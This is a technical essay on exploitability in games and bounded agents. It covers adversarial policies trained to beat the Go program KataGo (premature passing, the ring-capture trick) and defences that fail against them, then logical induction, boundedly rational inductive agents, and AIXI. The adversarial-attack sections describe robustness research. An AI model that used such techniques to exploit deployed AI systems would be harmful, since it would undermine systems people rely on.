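In very large games, researchers can estimate exploitability by training an opponent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) did this by combining search with reinforcement learning. The estimate converged to the true exploitability in small games, but in large ones it can only be a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more. The method also learned to exploit a version of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself.

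In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used a similar method against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network trained by self-play with a search through possible continuations. The attacker trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could get the network's evaluation of any position but had no access to the network's weights.

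The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a rule against premature passing and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

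| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

The last two rows are based on 50 games each. The attacker always searched 600 positions per move, so in the last row KataGo searched about 17,000 times as many and still lost most games. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and a later estimate put it at 10%. The attacker was not a strong Go player, since it lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

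These results are consistent with Ben-Porath's theorem. The player in his model makes the best use of its few states and hides a random choice that the opponent can discover only during play, whereas KataGo's attacker trained beforehand against a copy of it. KataGo also lost because it misjudged certain positions, which randomizing would not have corrected. Predictability had little to do with it, since both players in Go see the whole board and a perfect player wouldn't need to randomize.

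### Defenses that failed against the next attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that searched 32 positions per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. One of the other two put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the mistake. The last column of the table compares the computation used to train the attacker with that used to train the defended program.

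| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

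The 467% figure is misleading because it includes the computation used to train the original attacker, from which the new attacker was adapted, and because the transformer program had received little training. The adaptation alone took less computation than training the transformer program.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The attack in the first row was new and got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules prevented it from recapturing. A human amateur could avoid all of these mistakes.

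The defenses did increase the computation needed for an attack. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program that had gone through nine rounds when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. But the defended program never learned a general rule about rings, so an attacker could still beat it with a variation it hadn't seen.

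### When an attack fails

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. If wins count as 1, losses as −1, and each side plays black equally often, the value of Go is 0, so a win rate of 97.3% means that KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.946. Its exploitability was just as high before anyone trained an attacker and measured it.

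A failed attack can also make a program look safer than it is. During the nine rounds, three intermediate versions of KataGo seemed fairly robust because the attackers trained against them won few games. The final attacker beat all three, even when they searched many positions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training.

A more recent experiment with a digital card game supports the same conclusion. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) compared agents that were closely matched in direct play and found them 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. Each measurement came from a single training run, so another run might have produced a stronger attack on either agent.

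Tseng and colleagues also propose measuring a program by its training-compute robustness, the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games against it without using more computation per move than the program does. This measure resembles the (t, ε)-security of a cipher and has the same main weakness. Nobody can try every attack, so experiments give only an upper limit, which is the least training computation used by any successful attack found so far.

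To win half its games, an opponent never needs more training computation than the program used, because it can repeat the program's training and play the result against the original. If it can copy the program outright, it needs no training computation.

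## Can an agent be unexploitable by every fast program?

Some theorists choose a class of possible attackers, such as all polynomial-time programs, and design an agent from which no program in the class can extract unlimited gains. Logical induction does this for an agent's beliefs about mathematics, and the theory of boundedly rational inductive agents does it for an agent's choices.

### Bets on mathematical statements

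Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that people whose probabilities break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a single mathematical fact that the bettor doesn't know can also set up a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient bettor is completely safe. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) respond to this objection in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* by considering only bookmakers that are efficient programs.

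*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contains the full theory. Each mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's probability for φ on day n is the price at which it must buy or sell these shares that day. A theorem prover produces a growing list of proved statements. By day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

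The bookmakers are now traders, which are programs that each produce a daily strategy for turning the prices so far, including that day's, into buy and sell orders. An efficient trader produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so it can run for longer on later days.

To judge a trader, Garrabrant and colleagues value its cash and shares in every world that the proved statements leave open. A world labels every sentence true or false, in a way that respects the proved statements and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let V(n, w) be the value of the trader's holdings on day n in world w. The trader exploits the agent if

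- V(n, w) never falls below some fixed −b, on any day or in any world still open on that day
- V(n, w) has no upper limit

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. In the worst world not yet ruled out on day 9, the trader's nine shares are worthless and it has lost $4.50. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, so after n days the trader is ahead by 50 cents times n. The trader exploits the agent because its possible losses never exceed $4.50 while its gains grow without limit.

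A trader that buys 10 shares and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100, 1,000 and so on, may not count as an exploiter, because the amount it risks grows without limit. A trader that wins a billion dollars and then stops doesn't count either, because its gains are finite.

Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose shares in two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, and the theorem prover shows that at least one of the sentences is true. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10, even if the prover never proves either sentence on its own.

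### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors have a property by describing a trader that would exploit any agent without it. For example, if the price of a sentence kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could repeatedly buy one share low and sell it high. The price must therefore settle. In the limit, provable sentences have a price of $1, disprovable sentences have a price of $0, and the prices together obey the laws of probability. A sentence that the theorem prover can neither prove nor disprove has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1.

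An agent that waits for proofs can easily make its price for every theorem approach 1. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The statement that it does so on input n is quick to write down, but proving it may require running the program for a very long time. A logical inductor's day-n price for the nth statement still approaches 1 as n grows. If the price kept falling well short of 1, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and collect the dollar.

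The inductor also learns that the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" should add up to 1, long before it can determine which statement is true. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that an agent use logical induction to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate with it before any proof is available.

A logical inductor can give remote digits of pi odds between 0 and 1, which classical theory rules out. Take a series of rapidly growing positions in pi, and for each one the statement that the digit there is a 7. If no efficient method can pick out a subseries in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. Each statement's price goes to $0 or $1 only later, when the inductor has had time to find the digit.

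Good probabilities can look miscalibrated for a long time. Suppose one unpredictable digit decides the truth of the next 10 statements, another decides the next 100, and another the next 1,000. An agent should give each statement a probability of one half, but at some times most of the statements so far will have turned out true, and at others most will have turned out false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore guarantee a match between the agent's probabilities and the fraction of statements that are true only when that fraction settles down, or when the agent can learn earlier answers in time.

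### Finding prices no trader can exploit

There are infinitely many efficient traders, and each one's orders depend on the prices that the agent is trying to set. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues handles this in four steps:

1. List every efficient trader, by pairing every program with every polynomial. If a program hasn't finished within the number of steps that its polynomial allows, it places no order that day.
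2. Make a copy of each trader for each budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars, and scale down any order that could leave the copy more than b dollars in debt in some open world.
3. Combine the copies into one firm, which places 2^(−k−b) times the orders of trader k with budget b. The firm's members can lose at most $2 in total. Trader k joins on day k, so the firm is finite each day.
4. Set the day's prices so that the firm's trades that day gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Its total gains then stay below $1.

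If some efficient trader exploited these prices, its share of the firm's gains would grow without limit. The other members could lose at most $2, so the firm's gains would also grow without limit, which step 4 prevents.

To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting prices:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of φ shares the firm would buy at the old prices

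Sales count as negative purchases, and prices stay between $0 and $1. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm tries sets of fractional prices until it finds one that is close enough.

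The argument requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so it would trade at every price. A trader that shifts gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

The guarantee is very weak for practical purposes. From the sums above, a trader in place k on the list that keeps its possible losses below b dollars can win at most 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars after it joins. For the 100th trader and a budget of $10, that is about 4 × 10³³ dollars. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't require even this bound. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the definition, so a logical inductor could set absurd prices for the first billion days.

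No algorithm can compute how long to wait for good prices. Suppose we could calculate, for every sentence and every threshold below $1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were provable. We could then search for a proof of a given sentence and, at the same time, for a day on which its price was too low for a provable sentence. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. We could therefore decide whether each arithmetical sentence is provable, which is impossible.

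The algorithm is also extremely slow. It runs traders with ever larger polynomial time limits, so its running time outgrows every polynomial, and the search for prices adds to that. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge its "abysmal runtime" but don't give a figure, because the time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. It also can't focus on a question that matters to its user. Garrabrant and colleagues intend it as a theoretical model, and note that a version that guards only against faster classes of traders, such as linear-time ones, would run faster but learn less.

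### From prices to choices

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. An agent that used those probabilities to choose actions would need to know what would happen if it took an action that it won't take, and logical induction gives no guarantees about this. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives.

The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions relative to a class of hypotheses.

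The no-overestimation condition requires the agent's estimates not to exceed its rewards on average in the long run:

(1/T) · Σ (estimate − reward) ≤ 0 in the limit, summing over the first T rounds

The coverage condition applies to any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must test such a hypothesis by following its recommendations in some rounds, and must keep a record of the results:

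record = Σ (reward − promise), summing over the tests

This record must go to minus infinity over the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. So the agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis only if it keeps finding that the hypothesis promises too much.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, and it can avoid having to test any hypothesis by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis can promise more. To meet both, the agent has to estimate at least as much reward as any reliable hypothesis promises, and then receive at least as much as it estimated.

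The promises also protect against biased tests. Suppose each option is a number, and the reward for choosing it is that number. If the agent compares policies by average reward and tests "take the largest" only in rounds where all the numbers are small, that policy will look worse than an inferior one. But if a hypothesis recommends the largest number and promises exactly that number, the reward matches the promise in every test, so the hypothesis's record never falls and the agent can't keep rejecting it.

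### The pi bet, repeated

To apply this to the pi bet, Oesterheld and colleagues repeat the bet with later and later digits. In round t, the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward xₜ and a reward equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi.

1. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and promises xₜ. It always keeps its promise, so its record stays at 0. The agent can reject it only finitely often, so its estimate is eventually at least xₜ.
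2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent's choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits, the tests pay 0.5 on average and the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent's estimate is therefore eventually at least 0.49.
3. The same argument works for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the estimate is at least 1/2.
4. The agent can't overestimate in the long run, so its average reward must be at least the average of whichever is larger in each round, xₜ or 1/2. If it can't predict the digits, it can achieve this only by taking the digit in almost every round where xₜ is below 1/2, and the certain reward in almost every round where xₜ is above 1/2.

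If xₜ alternated between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent would learn to take the digit when xₜ is 0.4 and take xₜ when it is 0.6, for an average of 0.55. The digits have to look random to the agent as well as to the hypotheses, because the agent picks the test rounds. If it happened to test a good hypothesis mostly in rounds where the digit is 0, the hypothesis's record would fall and the agent could keep rejecting it.

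The agent also has to receive each reward before the next round. By round 333 the bet is on a digit beyond position 10¹⁰⁰, and no real bookmaker could compute that digit to pay the bet. A trader in a logical inductor's market can leave its bets open until a proof settles them.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(t·i²) for hypothesis i in round t.

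Coverage holds because each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate can therefore be too poor to win only if it has lost an unlimited amount in tests. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. With the formula above, that allowance is less than 24 over the first million rounds, so the agent overestimates by less than 0.000024 per round on average.

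But the agent may learn very slowly. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 1. The first hypothesis on the list recommends the worse option and correctly promises 0.5, and the tenth is the earliest to recommend the better one. The first hypothesis has enough allowance to bid 0.5 almost at once. The tenth gets only a hundredth as much allowance and, if ties go to the earlier hypothesis, needs more than 10²¹ rounds before it can outbid the first. At a million rounds a second, the agent would take the worse option for over 30 million years.

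A larger allowance, shrinking in proportion to 1/√t, would cut this wait to under a thousand rounds, but the average overestimate over the first million rounds could then be as high as about 0.003. The wait for the thousandth hypothesis on the list would still be more than 60 billion rounds. Both agents meet the definition, which applies only in the limit and permits any behavior in the first million rounds.

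### Why the agent needs more time than the class

The agent has to run the hypotheses in order to hold the auction, so it needs more computation than any one of them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no cleverer design can avoid this. A program runs in O(g(t)) time if it takes at most C·g(t) steps in round t, for some constant C. Suppose a class contains every hypothesis that runs in O(g(t)) time. An agent that covers this class can't itself run in O(g(t)) time, provided that in infinitely many rounds it has at least two options and estimates less than 1. The proof is a diagonal argument, which uses the agent's own program to build a hypothesis that it can't cover:

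1. Suppose the agent does run in O(g(t)) time.
2. Consider a hypothesis that runs a copy of the agent, sees what it will choose, recommends a different option and promises 1. (In rounds with only one option, or when the agent estimates 1, it promises 0.) This takes hardly longer than running the agent, so the hypothesis belongs to the class.
3. The hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, so the agent must test it.
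4. To test it, the agent would have to choose an option that it doesn't choose. The agent therefore never tests it, and doesn't cover the class.

For the same reason, an agent that covers every polynomial-time hypothesis can't run in polynomial time.

The auction can run in only slightly more time, O(g(t)·q(t)), where q is any easily computed function that grows without limit, however slowly. Each hypothesis has its own constant C, so no single multiple of g(t) is enough for all of them. The agent therefore starts with a few hypotheses and small constants, then gradually adds hypotheses and raises the constants.

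"Slightly more" refers only to the growth rate. The factor q has to cover the number of hypotheses the agent is running, multiplied by the largest constant the agent allows. If q(t) is log₂ log₂ t, it reaches only about 8 after 10⁸⁰ rounds, so the agent would still be running at most eight hypotheses. An agent that considers a million hypotheses has to run about a million programs in each round.

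The hypothesis in the proof succeeds because the agent has no secrets and an equally fast program can copy it. The proof would not work if the agent's choices depended on random bits that the hypothesis couldn't access. A person with a secret key is in a much better position than this agent, because encryption can protect them against attackers with far more computing power than they have.

### An offer that pays only if the agent refuses it

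Hypotheses that copy the agent create a problem similar to what Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. In that problem, an agent chooses between a guaranteed 1/2 and an offer that is worth 1 if the agent's program refuses it and 0 if the program accepts it.

A deterministic, logically omniscient agent can't make the best choice about this offer, because the best choice is always the opposite of the one it knows it will make. If it knows it will refuse, it also knows the offer is worth 1, so it should accept. If it knows it will accept, it also knows the offer is worth 0, so it should refuse.

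A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to refuse and take the 1/2. One hypothesis recommends refusing and promises 1/2, and refusing always yields 1/2, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 1/2. Accepting always yields 0, so the agent can average 1/2 only by refusing in almost every round. Each test of a hypothesis that recommends accepting and promises 1 lowers that hypothesis's record by 1, and the agent must keep testing it forever, but less and less often.

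The argument extends to any guaranteed payoff. Suppose that in each round t, some option guarantees at least Lₜ, and a hypothesis in the class can identify that option and calculate Lₜ. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. For example, if the agent can always decline to bet and keep its money, no scheme can make it lose money on average in the long run.

### What two such agents do to each other

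This guarantee is much weaker against an opponent whose moves depend on the agent's. Oesterheld and colleagues consider two boundedly rational inductive agents that play the same game repeatedly, each trying to maximize only its reward in the current round. Their folk theorem shows that the players can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than its pure maximin payoff, and that neither can do worse than that payoff in the long run.

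In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents can learn to cooperate. Each agent's estimate is a little below what it earns from cooperation. A hypothesis that recommends defecting may promise more, so the agent has to test it. But the agents are constructed so that the other one defects during these tests, and the hypothesis keeps failing. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but it depends on this coordination, so it doesn't imply that two separately designed agents would cooperate.

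The theorem also permits very unequal results. In matching pennies, the pure maximin payoff is −1, so one agent may win about 99% of the rounds forever while the other averages about −0.98. The loser still meets both conditions, because its estimates are low enough and every hypothesis with higher estimates fails its tests. An agent can therefore count as rational under this definition while losing almost every round of a game whose value is 0.

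### Should a rational agent have to randomize?

Most theories of learning from experience use a different standard, called regret minimization. An agent's regret is how much more the best hypothesis in a class would have earned than the agent did. The agent's average regret should approach 0, a property known as Hannan consistency. In matching pennies, at least one of "always heads" and "always tails" would have broken even or better against any sequence of moves by the opponent. An agent whose average regret approaches 0 therefore earns at least 0 per round on average in the long run, unlike the loser above.

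An agent must randomize to be unexploitable by every opponent. A deterministic agent always gets 1/2 less than it could have from the adversarial offer. If it refuses, it gets 1/2 when accepting would have paid 1, and if it accepts, it gets 0 when refusing would have paid 1/2. If the agent instead decides by tossing a fair private coin, and the offer pays 1 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of refusing, both options pay 1/2 on average and the regret disappears.

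Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can almost always randomize privately. To predict an agent's choices, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of its machine, and any random input it receives, such as a video stream. But they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on private randomization. They also show that regret minimization can reduce the agent's actual reward. In their example, a version of Newcomb's problem, the rewards depend on the probability p that the agent chooses the first option. That option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more.

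| Chance of choosing the first option | Average reward | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimizes regret always takes the second option and earns 0.25, though it could have earned 0.75. Its regret is 0 because the first option would also have paid only 0.25, given how unlikely the agent was to choose it. Similarly, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that regret-minimizing agents necessarily end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

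Vanishing regret protects an agent with a private coin from an opponent that tries to outguess it, but can lead the agent to a poor result when its own odds determine the rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions allow the agent to do well when its odds determine the rewards, but don't protect it from being outguessed. A designer who expects the agent to play zero-sum games has good reason to require randomization.

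### A losing market for every trader

Diagonal arguments also limit traders. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows that for every deterministic computable trader there is a computable market in which it never makes a profit, however long it computes before each trade. The program that generates the market's prices contains a copy of the trader. Whenever the copy holds shares, the price falls by, for example, 10%, and whenever it bets on a fall, the price rises by 10%. If it does neither, the price still moves, but the trader gains nothing.

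For example, suppose a trader holds one share in the first period, shorts one share in the second, and holds nothing in the third. The price goes from 100 to 90, then to 99, then to 108.9, so the trader loses 10, then 9, then nothing. The trades don't affect the prices, which are fixed in advance, and someone could compute any of them without knowing anything about the trader.

The market depends on the trader, so the order of "every" and "some" matters:

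| Claim | True? |
|---|---|
| For every computable trader, some computable market denies it any profit | Yes |
| Some market makes every computable trader lose | No |
| For every computable market whose price always moves, some computable trader profits in every period | Yes |
| Some computable trader profits in every computable market | No |
| Some computable market denies every efficient trader unlimited gains at limited risk | Yes |

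The second claim is false because a trader that always holds shares and one that always bets on a fall can't both lose when the price moves. The third is true because a trader can contain a copy of the market's program and use it to calculate the next price.

The last claim is that logical inductors exist, meaning that a single market can protect against all efficient traders. This is compatible with the third claim because a trader that runs Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm to calculate tomorrow's prices is not efficient. The protection is also weaker than in Svozil's markets, since it rules out unlimited gains but not every gain.

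Svozil presents the result as a restatement of known ideas rather than a new theorem. The construction requires the trader to state its positions as exact numbers. If the trader only supplies better and better approximations, the market's program may never determine whether a position is exactly zero. Svozil shows that some traders of this kind gain in at least one period in every computable market where prices move by a fixed percentage, although some market can still keep their total gain from ever rising above zero.

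### Traders outside the class

Logical inductors have no guarantee against traders that take more than polynomial time. Suppose efficient programs can't predict the 2ⁿ-th decimal digit of pi, so that on day n the price of "this digit is a 7" is about 10 cents. A trader with exponential time can compute the digit and buy a share only when the statement is true. It then waits for the theorem prover to confirm the digit and collects $1 before looking for the next 7. It gains about 90 cents each time, so its total gains have no limit.

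The inductor does become safe against such traders, but only if they trade rarely. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that the prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4,294,967,296 and so on form a logical inductor against exponential-time traders. The nth day in this series is day 2^(2ⁿ), which is late enough that a program running in time polynomial in the day number can do what an exponential-time trader does in the nth round.

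## How close can a computable agent come to the ideal one?

Logical inductors and boundedly rational inductive agents try to do well against a limited class of programs. Marcus Hutter instead started with AIXI, an agent that considers every computable environment and has unlimited time. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, then constructs a version that a computer could in principle run.

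### An agent with no budget

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know how its environment produces them, so it considers every program q that could. A program of ℓ(q) bits has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), which means that each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI discards the programs that contradict what it has seen so far and scores each plan p by

score(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(p, q), over all remaining programs q

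where R(p, q) is the total reward that the plan would collect from environment q up to some horizon. A plan specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest score, then repeats the calculation in the next cycle.

Suppose only two programs remain and AIXI has one action left. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1. In the second, which is 12 bits long, pressing the right button gives a reward of 5. All other presses give no reward. The first program has four times the weight of the second, but pressing the right button still has the higher expected reward, by a ratio of 5 to 4.

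The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which learns quickly. If some 1,000-bit program prints a sequence of bits, the method will assign the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times. Each time this happens, programs with at least half of the remaining weight are ruled out. The true program always keeps its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the total weight, which starts at no more than 1, can halve at most 1,000 times.

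AIXI would soon recognize the digits of pi and could then compute any digit it had to bet on. It could also decrypt RSA messages. Hutter notes that a short program can do this by factoring the public key, and AIXI puts no limit on the program's running time.

No computer can run AIXI. AIXI has to determine what each program outputs so that it can discard the ones that contradict its experience. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can tell them from slow ones.

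Some uncomputable quantities are limit computable, which means that a program can print a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical research, and prove that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, is not. One obstacle is that two actions may have the same value, and although either would do, it is hard to establish that they are tied. The other is that Hutter's formula for an infinite future considers only environments that keep producing output forever, which no finite computation can confirm.

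Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by accepting any action within ε of the best and by defining value one step at a time. The resulting agent is limit computable but not computable. An agent that already knew its environment could compute an action within ε of the best, so only learning about an unknown environment remains uncomputable.

### Searching through all programs

Limit computability gives no bound on running time, but Levin search has a definite bound for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring. Leonid Levin published the method in 1973 (Chedid, 2017, *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*). It runs all programs in parallel, giving each ℓ-bit program a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the machine's time. It checks every output and stops at the first correct answer. If some ℓ-bit program finds the answer in t steps, including the check, Levin search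 needs at most about 2^ℓ·t steps.

| Length of the program | Slowdown, at most | Total time if the program needs a millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10⁶ | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | 10¹² | 35 years |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

Levin search's slowdown doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If any polynomial-time program can factor large numbers, Levin search can do it in polynomial time too, and a programmer could write Levin search today without knowing that program. Asymptotic bounded optimality gives the same kind of guarantee, though Levin search's constant factor is enormous.

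Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduces the factor to 5 and drops the requirement that answers be easy to check. His algorithm starts from a specification of the right answers, which may be a slow program, and divides the machine's time among three processes:

1. The first gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the specified answer and takes at most t(x) steps on input x.
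2. The second also gets 10%, and calculates these time bounds for the current input.
3. The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound found so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5·t(x) + d·(time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

The doubling runs can multiply the running time by 4, as they do in Russell and Subramanian's universal program, and because they get only 80% of the machine's time, the factor rises to 5. The numbers d and c depend on p but not on the input. Most of the overhead is in c, which covers the search for the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c is about 10³⁰⁹ steps, ignoring a further constant factor.

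Nobody knows a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n² log n steps, but if a provably correct one exists, Hutter's algorithm already achieves that growth rate. The benefit would appear only for matrices larger than anyone will ever multiply.

A theorem that Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s seems to rule out any such algorithm. It shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for any program that solves them, a much faster one exists. For some of these problems, given any program that takes T steps, another takes at most log₂ T steps on all but finitely many inputs.

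Hutter's algorithm is itself a program, so these problems also have programs that are much faster than it. This is compatible with his guarantee, which covers only programs with a proof of correctness and a proven time bound. The programs that beat his algorithm by a wide margin must lack such a proof, or have only a loose time bound or one that takes too long to calculate. Blum's theorem does not rule out bounded optimality on a fixed machine, because the ever faster programs eventually become too long to fit on it.

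### What AIXI costs with a cap

Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, considers only programs of at most ℓ bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and a claim about how much reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, go through every string of P bits and keep those that prove that some program never claims more than its true expected reward, calculated with AIXI's weights.
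2. Of the programs with such proofs, keep those of at most ℓ bits.
3. In each cycle, run all of them for up to t steps. A program that doesn't finish in time claims 0.
4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest claim.

The claims resemble the promises in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, but instead of testing them, AIXItl listens only to programs that provably never exaggerate.

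AIXItl takes about 2^ℓ·t steps per cycle, where ℓ is the maximum program length in bits and t is the maximum number of steps each program can run. If programs are capped at 40 bits, which is enough for five characters of text, and each runs for a millisecond, AIXItl could need 35 years for each action. Its setup takes about P²·2^P steps, where P is the maximum proof length in bits. For proofs of 1,000 bits, that is about 10³⁰⁷ steps.

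In return, AIXItl always claims at least as much reward as any program within the caps that has such a proof. This does not guarantee that it earns as much, because a program may act very well but be unable to justify a high claim, and AIXItl then does not use it. Hutter also points out that AIXItl may switch programs in every cycle, so one program may have to continue a plan that another began.

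### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. This matters little for prediction, because translating a program into another language adds a fixed number of bits and therefore a limited number of errors. For AIXI, however, the choice of machine can determine everything the agent does, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Hutter had expected it to matter only slightly.

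For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, one can define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter give this environment weight 1/2 and the usual mixture of all environments weight ε/2. As long as the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can change their relative weights.

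With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that pressing right would end all reward. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, it expects at most 0.0099 from pressing right. It therefore presses left as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if the right button would give a reward of 1 every time.

For an agent with a finite lifetime, AIXI would follow any given policy under some choice of weights. Another choice makes all policies equally good, because it has the same effect as scrambling the agent's actions with random bits before they reach the environment.

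Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments contains all computable ones. For any two policies that act differently, some environment rewards an agent for doing what the first one does, so the second can't do at least as well in every environment.

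These reference machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. An agent that sometimes explored would eventually discover that the right button is harmless, but exploring could be disastrous in an environment where one wrong move actually ends all reward. AIXI is optimal only relative to its reference machine, which plays the same role for it as the designer's assumed probabilities p(E) do for a bounded optimal program.

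### Opponents as capable as the agent

AIXI also has trouble with other agents like itself, whatever the reference machine. It considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable. A smaller agent of the same design has the same problem. Like a boundedly rational inductive agent, it needs more computation than the programs it considers, so those programs don't include an equally capable opponent. As Kosoy and Pathak (2026) put it in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, an agent can assume that its hypotheses include the truth only if it is more expressive than its environment.

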